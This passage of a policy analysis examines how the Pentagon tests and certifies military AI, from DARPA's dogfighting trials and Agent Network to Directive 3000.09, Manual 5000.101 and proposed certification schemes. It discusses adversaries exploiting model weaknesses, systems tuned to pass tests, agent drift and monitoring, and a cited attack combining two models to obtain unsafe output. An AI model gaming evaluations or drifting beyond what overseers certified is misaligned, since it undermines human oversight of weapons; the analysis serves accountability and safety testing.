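People's behaviour can also change when the danger becomes real. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes DARPA moving its dogfighting program from a simulator, where it had easily beaten a human pilot, to a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. According to Josh Wallin of CNAS, the test pilots switched the program off because of many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation. The simulator victories therefore showed only how the program performed when nobody would interrupt it.

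The test may also omit the decisive case. If a dangerous situation occurs once in every 1,000 approaches, a random sample of 299 has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. Testers can add the dangerous situations they think of. But Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in a model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, so a case that looks close to a tested one may still go wrong. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can generalise to untested scenarios only if they understand how the system makes its decisions. Without that understanding, testers may not know which untested cases are similar enough for a pass to count as evidence about them.

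An opponent makes this worse by choosing the cases. Suppose the airfield team fails in 1 per cent of trials, and all the failures involve one kind of decoy at dusk. An opponent who discovers this will send that decoy at dusk, and the failure rate could rise to nearly 100 per cent. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how quickly opponents can find new weaknesses and how quickly developers can counter them. They think this may require testers to move away from predefined attacks. If opponents find a new weakness every 20 days and each repair takes 30 days, the system always has at least one open weakness. Cutting the repair time to 10 days would leave it exposed about half the time.

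Developers can tune a system to the test without cheating, by fixing the faults the last exercise exposed. Porter and colleagues add that a system over-optimised for one task may be harder to upgrade or transfer to a related one. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Software with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test on a single attempt, but about a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Testers should therefore publish the number of attempts along with the pass.

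MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a letter of 19 October 2026 about Project Agincourt, the reorganisation of autonomous systems that Hegseth ordered in September. In the letter, two officials, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the Pentagon would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. This is a better basis for spending than a sales presentation, but it gives every company a stronger reason to tune its systems to the exercises.

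### When the software changes after the test

A pass also loses value as the software changes. At the launch of a CNAS report, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contrasted AI with older command software. The Air Force upgraded that software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and gradual fielding. With AI, he said, updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years".

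Shanahan argued that AI that isn't updated during a war will go stale, that the enemy will corrupt it, and that it could then be worse than having no AI. Rather than slowing the updates, he suggested moving some testing to individual units, where specially qualified people might wear a patch like graduates of the Air Force Weapons School. He thought testing could no longer be "one and done", and that fear of losing to China could tempt the Pentagon to shorten it, in which case the faults would appear on the battlefield.

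Official policy now favours speed. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) directed its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department also listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" to remove, created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as treating barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

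Shanahan's argument partly supports this policy, since an old model can be dangerous too. But an update that protects a crew from last month's decoy can also introduce a mistake they have never seen. The update would count as a success under the strategy's speed measures whether or not it introduced such a mistake.

After an update, testers can sometimes avoid starting again by replaying recorded tracks through both versions of the airfield software and counting how many labels change. Suppose earlier tests showed that the team mishandles less than 1 per cent of tracks, and the update changes the label on 0.5 per cent of them. Even if the crew mishandle every changed track, the new rate should stay below 1.5 per cent on tracks like the recorded ones. This method assumes that the crew treat the unchanged labels as they did before, and it doesn't work if the update changes the display or adds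 a function.

### Agent Network

Replaying recordings is harder with AI agents, which choose their own steps and may behave differently even when nobody has updated them. The Pentagon's main public example is Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's AI office leads the project with three regional commands, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

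The announcement says that commanders will make every decision and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It does not specify a failure rate, a number of trials or a test of whether commanders catch bad options. The January strategy, by contrast, requires monthly reports on deployment speed for Agent Network and the six other projects in its group.

A defence intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official was referring to agents across the department, where many offices are starting to build their own.

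### Eight assumptions behind a test

Richard and colleagues use Agent Network as their opening example. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They derived from these practices eight assumptions that testers make about a system, and grouped the assumptions into four clusters. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

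| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent combines its tools into actions nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay within a known set | New tools or agents join after the test |
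| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes while its version number does not |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Results for the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input, and sound parts can form a contradictory plan |
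| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Opacity and delegation make it harder to follow and leave less time |

One of their scenarios shows how sampling can fail. A planning agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes might label both "unit reassignments" and test only the maintenance unit's move.

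Agent Network, as publicly described, weakens several of these assumptions because its agents scan many systems and the department wants to make more agents available through a common network. It is unclear from public accounts whether the agents keep memories between sessions, so the argument about memory may or may not apply.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe or effective. They propose ten narrower claims, which testers might support with mature enough methods:

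- For specifiability, the agent has a bounded role and context, evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect.
- For stability, testers can separate a real change in behaviour from normal variation, they can trace its cause and judge whether it was justified, and authorised corrections reach every relevant part of the system's memory in time.
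- For composability, testers can measure and explain how the assembled system departs from the results for its parts, observe the messages between agents, trace failures and the spread of errors, and detect unexpected capabilities or goals.

The evidence for these claims is still thin. For example, evaluators could ask another AI model to judge an agent's steps, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well across all types of task. In another experiment they cite, attackers who combined two models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. Although the experiment did not involve a command system, it is a good reason to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

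None of the ten claims is about whether a human can supervise the system, because Richard and colleagues left that question to later research with human subjects. The answer would also depend on the stability results, since a commander can't learn how far to trust a system whose error rate keeps changing. Testers also need a measured error rate to judge whether the commander's trust is justified.

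This limit is reasonable for a review, but it leaves out the part of the Pentagon's promise that most reassures the public. Human-machine exercises could supply some of the missing evidence by recording how often commanders reject Agent Network's bad options and why. A high approval rate alone would be ambiguous because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine.

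Richard and colleagues did not test any system, and classified programmes may already have better methods. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that an old test covers a changed system, and the public announcement of Agent Network contains no argument for such a claim.

### Recovering some of the confidence

Officials can make a pass more informative by approving the software for a narrower operating envelope. If they allow the airfield software only when the radar and camera pictures are clear, four of the eight conditions no longer need testing and the number of trials falls from 2,392 to 1,196. But they can't exclude decoys, because the opponent decides when to send them. The crew also need to recognise when jamming has taken them outside the envelope and have another way to defend the base. Richard and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars can define an envelope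 by weather, type of road and speed, whereas a contested military operation is much harder to describe in advance.

Bayesian methods let testers count earlier evidence. Testers begin with a probability for each possible failure rate and update it as results arrive. If they treat all failure rates as equally likely at first, they would need 298 failure-free live trials to reach a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent. If they already had 300 failure-free simulator trials and counted each as half a live one, they would need only 148 live trials. The half weighting is a judgement, however, and someone eager to field the system could choose a higher weighting. Testers should therefore fix it before the live trials and defend it in the assurance case.

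Testers can also save trials by checking the results as they come in. In a sequential test, they set rules beforehand for when to stop early and pass or fail the team. Suppose they want a 5 per cent risk of passing a team whose failure rate is 1 per cent, and the same risk of failing one whose rate is 0.1 per cent. Under a standard version of the method, a team passes after 326 clean trials. If it fails once, it must reach 581 trials in total without a second failure, and a second failure within the first 185 trials means it fails the test. The better team's chance of passing is about 95 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in the fixed test of 299 trials. Restarting the count after each failure would not be sequential testing, because any team would eventually pass by luck.

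Monitoring a system in service can capture scenarios that nobody included in the exercise, because it records real weather, real opponents and crews who have stopped thinking about the test. Bayesian and sequential methods cannot do this. For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system, feeding it a sample of live inputs and checking whether the fielded version has drifted from it. This could reveal a change that no version number records.

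Monitoring is slow when mistakes are rare. If an airfield sees 30 objects a night and the software mislabels 1 per cent of them, it will take 640 nights to collect 192 wrong labels, the number that testers seeded in the exercise. Twenty airfields that pool their records could do it in about a month. The more serious problem is that some of the failures will affect real aircraft, so monitoring is a poor replacement for a test that could have found them first.

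In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that human teams already check some of its agents every day. He added that the command retrains the agents where necessary and is gradually letting them do more alone. For now, a human remains involved in all their work.

Other programmes are less prepared. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects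 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

An expiry date stops an old pass from counting after the system has changed. The evidence might expire after six months, when the software version changes, when somebody connects a new tool, or when monitoring shows a drop in performance. Richard and colleagues would also make a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For an agent with a memory, the date and the performance trigger matter most, since the agent can change while its version number stays the same.

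Testers may not be able to replace expired evidence fast enough. Suppose they wanted to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in all eight airfield conditions, with half the objects friendly and three minutes per track. Twelve crews working four hours a day would need about 50 days, even before correcting for correlated decisions. If the software changed every 30 days, the evidence would expire before they finished. Officials would have to slow the updates, accept a weaker claim or field the new version without valid evidence of how crews perform with it.

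## What do the rules in force require?

American rules already require the Pentagon to test an autonomous weapon against an enemy who adapts, and to retest it when its software changes. They don't require a single test in which ordinary crews face poor data, deceptive data and little time to decide. The two main documents are DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, and DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers the operational testing of AI more broadly.

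### What Directive 3000.09 asks of every weapon

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic developmental and operational tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procedure the department uses to buy them. Together with training and doctrine, the tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

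The 2012 version used the word "ensure", and Scharre (2023), of CNAS, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so a programme could claim it after 29 or 2,995 trials without a failure.

The directive's definition of failure lists causes such as jamming, spoofing, decoys and human error, which match the conditions in a stressed exercise quite well. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

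The directive addresses decision time only indirectly. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets its operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That implies a minimum decision window, but the directive doesn't specify its length or require a test of whether crews can act within it. If the airfield gun fires 4 seconds after a label appears and the crew need 15 seconds to check the label, a tester could reasonably argue that the gun doesn't meet the definition.

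The directive also requires the military departments to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate human judgment and to use the weapon with care. The departments must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. Certification, which the Patriot crews of 2003 also had, records that the training took place but need not record how many wrong labels the crew caught.

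After the initial operational test, testers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. They should use automated tools for this wherever feasible. These tools are good at finding faults that an update introduces, but they can't detect whether a crew now trusts the software too much. A change that gives the weapon a new operating state can require further tests.

### Who reviews a weapon, and who may waive the review

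Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before fielding, they must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions. They must also verify that its displays, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is the directive's strongest demand concerning people because it requires a demonstration. A human-machine exercise would be an obvious way to provide that, but the directive doesn't specify one.

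The directive exempts many weapons from review by these officials. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. Similar exemptions cover the defence of vehicles and ships, and non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force.

Neither version of the airfield gun would therefore need senior review. One is semi-autonomous, and the other, which fires at drones unless the crew stop it, defends an occupied base. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the same base-defence exemption when used against missiles aimed at a base. The exemption depends on what commanders intend the weapon to hit, and the Patriot crews who killed three allied airmen thought they were firing at missiles.

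An exempt weapon must still undergo the directive's tests, but no senior official outside the normal buying process has to examine the results.

The reviews may also be rare. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. The 2019 statement predates the current directive, so it can't show how often the reviews happen today.

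The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver clause covers that review and its criteria but doesn't mention the directive's separate section on testing. On the text of the directive, the testing requirements therefore still apply to a weapon whose review is waived.

### Where Manual 5000.101 puts the three stressors

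The Department of Defense's testing manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), is more detailed. It mentions most of what a stressed exercise needs, but in separate places.

| Part of a stressed exercise | What the manual requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | Testers use simulation to explore failures and performance in degraded states | How bad the data must be, and whether a crew must work with them |
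| Adversarial input | Survivability and lethality tests include evasion and data poisoning | Whether a crew must face the resulting errors |
| Short decision window | Testers assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | How many seconds the users have |
| Representative crew | Testers follow the department's general rules for operational tests | Whether the same crew must meet all the stressors at once |

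A programme could meet these requirements with a simulation of bad weather, a laboratory attack on the model and a calm user trial, all in different months. An experienced test team could combine them into one exercise. The manual neither discourages nor requires this, so a programme manager who is short of money could keep the tests separate.

The manual sets no pass mark for catching machine errors either, so each programme has to decide what counts as good enough. It calls for testers to measure "response time" and "workload", but defines the first as how quickly the system responds and the second as how much work the system can handle. Elsewhere it does call for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

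The manual is stronger on what happens after fielding. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will repeat when sensors, data feeds or threats change, and the programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to disengage a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version. If programmes follow these rules, a test pass shouldn't remain valid for long after the tested software has changed.

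The director of the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, may approve exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list. The director's job is testing, whereas the deputy secretary, who can waive a weapon's senior review, has much wider responsibilities.

### Software that only advises

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. However, it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to rank targets the operator has selected. The airfield's labelling software would therefore count as part of a weapon if engineers built it into the gun's controls. It would probably not count if it ran on a separate map and the crew radioed the gun team, even with the same labels, crew and time to decide.

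The testing manual covers the labelling software in both cases. But it excludes generative AI, so a language model that suggests targets to a commander on a separate screen can fall outside both texts.

General rules on operational testing may still apply to such a tool, but they don't include the manual's specific AI requirements. Agent Network could be in this position if its agents run on generative models, as most current AI agents do. The department has promised to test Agent Network rigorously, but that promise covers only this project, and the department could change it without changing the rules.

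### What changed in 2026

President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security in early June 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it replaced an earlier national security memorandum and rests on four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference. These are all properties of the software, and a system could have every one of them and still present its advice in a way that leads crews to accept its few mistakes.

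The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, which would have ended in early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so that directive is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires of weapons. It is less clear whether the department has revised the testing manual since December 2024.

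The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 could weaken the directive and the manual without rewriting them. Both are department policy, not statute, so the strategy's waiver board could presumably set aside parts of either. The board could not waive the federal law that requires major weapon programmes to complete an operational test before full production, but much AI software is too small to count as a major programme.

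The strategy's 30-day target applies to new commercial AI models. The leading ones are generative, so the department has no procedures in its testing manual for the models it wants to adopt fastest. Thirty days might be enough to replay recorded cases through a new model, but it is very little time to recruit representative crews, train them and run an exercise.

The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with this approach. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. This definition helps officials decide which models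 to buy, but not how to test a crew that uses one.

In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine, which isn't public. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its account, republished by NDTV, describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

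The doctrine leaves the testing rules unchanged but describes a different job for the operator. In the pooled experiments on automation, people who handed more of the work to a machine recovered less well when it failed. An exercise showing that crews can approve recommendations sensibly would therefore be weak evidence that they can monitor a system that acts by itself.

Responsibility for testing may shift too. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadlines listed in the article cover career fields, legislation and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

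The new command is to have "service-like authorities", but Directive 3000.09 doesn't name it among the organisations that must test what they build or buy. The directive assigns most testing duties to the military departments, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Amending it to add the command would be easy, and leaving the command out could cause arguments over who is responsible for testing.

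### Who is left to enforce the rules

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The order cut the office's staff of 94, including 82 civilians, by more than half, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 82 civilians in the earlier count.

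A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff reported taking on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that staff mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. These gaps are a particular problem for AI because an overseer who doesn't understand jamming will struggle to judge whether a test of a crew under jamming was realistic. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a fielded weapon with a hidden fault.

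Some staff also worried that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 forbids this for autonomous weapons, because its testing requirements apply regardless of the route. But someone still has to notice when a programme skips a test, and DOT&E now has fewer people to do so.

In an October report, GAO examined the Pentagon's AI office, which leads the work on Responsible AI. The office's plans include 64 efforts, among them tools and processes for applying the department's ethical principles. Military Times reported that 29 of the efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February. A council meant to resolve problems didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department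 said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

Most of the 64 efforts build administrative structures, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't measure how many AI systems are unsafe or untested. The survey of ten projects is more relevant here. KJZZ reported that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction.

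The six reports of operational risks in the same survey are hard to interpret, because finding a risk may be a sign of proper testing, and teams that reported none may not have looked. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but it hadn't acted on them by 22 October.

### The case for removing barriers

Hegseth argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said when announcing the new command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In January he called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable in a race over military AI. A force that spends two years certifying a defence against last year's drones will lose people while it waits. The war in Ukraine is a strong example for his argument,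 since drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties there.

The Pentagon's AI office moved under the department's research and engineering side in August 2025. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the office, but its acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had created "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly".

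GAO's December 2025 comparison of the department's testing policies with leading practices in product development gives some support for reform. Those practices are to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for buying software and meeting urgent needs reflected some of them, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. Programme managers could therefore follow every rule and still discover very late that crews can't use the system.

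This finding justifies earlier and more frequent tests, but it is a weak case for fewer testers. Short exercises at each software release would find problems sooner than one large exercise at the end, but they would still need people to run them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". His point is persuasive where a test finds that crews follow wrong advice, because that fault harms both the mission and bystanders. It is less useful to a commander who must choose immediately between an imperfect defence and no defence.

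### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom, most NATO members and China are parties. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

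A legal review needs test evidence, since a lawyer can't judge from a written description whether a weapon will distinguish a tank from a bus. But Article 36 prescribes no test, and the review it requires concerns whether the weapon is lawful, while an exercise shows how crews perform with it. A gun that shoots down small drones is plainly lawful in many circumstances. If tired crews at one airfield also fire at a light aeroplane once in 100 approaches, the weapon doesn't become unlawful in itself, although the base would have a strong reason not to use it that way.

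It is unclear whether such reviews apply to advisory software. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" or merely a tool for staff work, and the treaty doesn't settle the question.

### Britain, NATO, the European Union and China

The British Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part was published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, so it does not distinguish sharply between weapons and systems that give advice, as the American directive does. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rulebook binds the ministry as internal policy, but it does not appear to require a combined exercise with set levels of jamming, deception and time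 pressure.

NATO has principles for military AI but no testing rule. Its 2021 AI strategy says military AI should have well-defined uses and undergo testing and assurance throughout its life, in wording close to that of the Pentagon's ethical principles. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board to help members apply its principles. Each member still decides how to test its own systems, which could become a problem when a crew from one country relies on labels produced by another country's software.

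The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk civilian systems, including human oversight, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a military system to a civilian airport, the Act can apply to that civilian use. Airport staff might then have legal safeguards against relying too heavily on the software, while an air force crew using the same software would not.

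China has published positions on military AI, including a 2021 paper for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons that called for human control and compliance with international humanitarian law. No Chinese equivalent of the American testing manual appears to be public. Outsiders can't tell from the diplomatic papers whether the People's Liberation Army has demanding internal rules or hardly any.

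### Duties, guidance and voluntary practice

| Status | Rule or practice | Does it cover advisory software? | Does it require all three stressors together, with representative crews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | US statutes on operational testing | Only within programmes the statutes cover | No; they require realistic combat conditions and typical users but don't name the stressors |
| Binding law | Article 36, for parties to the protocol | Disputed | No; it requires a legal finding |
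| Binding law with a military exemption | EU AI Act | Not for exclusively military use | No |
| Binding department policy | Directive 3000.09 | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | No; it requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries |
| Binding department policy | Manual 5000.101 | Yes, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | No; it treats the stressors separately |
| Binding ministry policy | Britain's JSP 936, first part | Yes | Apparently not |
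| Guidance | The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets and its developmental test guidebooks | Yes | No |
| Voluntary commitment | NATO's principles of responsible use | Yes | No |
| Voluntary practice | The Air Force's DASH sprints | Yes | No; public accounts report no attack on the software |

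## What certification regimes have been proposed?

No rule in force requires ordinary crews to face bad data, deception and a short decision window in the same test. Several people have proposed stricter certification, but they disagree about whether to certify the weapon, the AI model, the human-machine team or the whole organisation's readiness to use the system.

### Cummings: the weapon must beat a person

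Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She was responding to campaigners who want every use of an autonomous weapon to stay under "meaningful human control". She objects that nobody agrees what that phrase means. It might mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away, or watching it until impact with the power to abort, a task people under stress often fail at.

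Her examples are human mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. In 1994 American fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. The planners in Belgrade's case had time to check a fixed target, while the fighter pilots had to identify moving aircraft quickly.

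Cummings wants two separate certifications. A senior commander would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. The manufacturer and the military service would have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. Against moving targets, a weapon would have to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", including when events change suddenly. In 2019 she thought machine vision was nowhere near good enough, but she argued that armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

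The standards would be international, and nobody has written them yet. Cummings would also end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers when their weapons cause battlefield accidents. That would give manufacturers a financial reason to look for rare failures that an acceptance test might miss.

Comparing the weapon with people gives testers a concrete pass mark, but it takes many trials. If crews misidentify 5 per cent of tracks and the weapon 2 per cent, testers need to run about 460 tracks with the crews and another 460 with the weapon to have a four-in-five chance of demonstrating the difference. Because people serve only as the benchmark, the test wouldn't show whether anyone would catch the weapon's remaining mistakes, and a weapon that beat the average crew could still be very hard to supervise. Her proposal is also limited to offensive weapons. She notes that armed forces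 let defensive systems such as Patriot fire by themselves because people react too slowly, but Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are a good reason to certify those systems too.

### Tate and colleagues: a licence that widens with the evidence

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier et al., 2016) proposes licensing military systems in a similar way to drivers. A licence to drive a car does not cover a bus, and it doesn't prove that the driver will never crash. Similarly, an authority would license a system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating. In many cases, the licence would cover a team of people and machines.

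Licences would cover more conditions as evidence accumulated. In an example from Tate and colleagues, a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for strong winds or ground with obstacles, but not both together, and finally for general use. Each mode of human control would need its own licence. At the airfield, an authority could license the counter-drone software first for clear weather, then for rain or for decoys, and for decoys in rain only after testing the two together.

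The evidence would go into "dependability cases", which extend the assurance case beyond safety to security, reliability and effectiveness. Tate and colleagues propose judging test results with "normative oracles", which are independent standards of good behaviour. An oracle needs an answer key, a way of grading the system against it, and a score. It need not work out the best action in advance, because it is much easier to see that a vehicle is stuck than to choose its path. Oracles can also grade operators and how they work with the machine, and people can play both the operators and the adversary in the proposed test environment.

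A fault in the Boeing 787 shows why the oracle must remain independent. Engineers built an existing check for misaligned transponder data packets into the software that handled them. They set no new standard for that software and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. If the makers of the counter-drone software build the testers' error check into their product, the testers will likewise need a new check.

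A design change can invalidate the arguments behind an existing licence, and developers then have to license the system again. For systems that learn in service, Tate and colleagues recommend periodic recertification and suggest that testing may never end. They hoped that evidence about unchanged parts could be reused, but found few concrete methods for combining licences for parts into a licence for the whole.

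Existing military safety bodies are candidates for the licensing authority. A later summary from the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that bodies such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group already act much like certifiers, but their work isn't well integrated with development or other tests. The institute expects integrating it to be a major cultural and organisational challenge.

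### Ruzic: a red team with the power to block

In a December 2025 Small Wars Journal article that cites the Tornado case, defence analyst Branko Ruzic calls for red teams that can stop a deployment. At present, he writes, a programme manager can acknowledge a red team's findings, call the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. Ruzic would treat any weakness that could lead to attacks on allies as a mission-critical failure. He would staff the teams with data scientists, operational planners, electronic-warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces.

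Before leaving controlled testing, a targeting or identification system would also have to pass accredited simulations. These would include degraded and spoofed sensors, lost communications that leave the AI with old data, rare cases with severe consequences, the equipment of many allies, and captured vehicles. In one of the proposal's examples, a model might label a Soviet-designed T-72 tank in friendly hands as hostile with 89 per cent confidence because its training data contained such tanks only on the enemy side.

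Contracts would require a documented history of the training data, measures of how well the model withstands attack, and logs that nobody can alter. Battalion and brigade commanders would have clear authority to switch off a misbehaving system and return to manual procedures.

This proposal comes closest to an operational red team whose findings have consequences, but its accreditation process tests the AI more than the crew. Ruzic wants operators to practise against plausible but wrong recommendations, but he makes this part of training rather than a condition for accreditation. He also describes decisions that people must make in seconds, yet his accreditation conditions include no time limit. A model could therefore pass every simulation and then go to a crew who had never rejected one of its labels.

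### Readiness scales for AI and for its users

Defence programmes commonly rate a technology's maturity using Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that these levels suit hardware better than AI. A model might reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on data unlike its training set.

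They propose five criteria that a system must meet before deployment:

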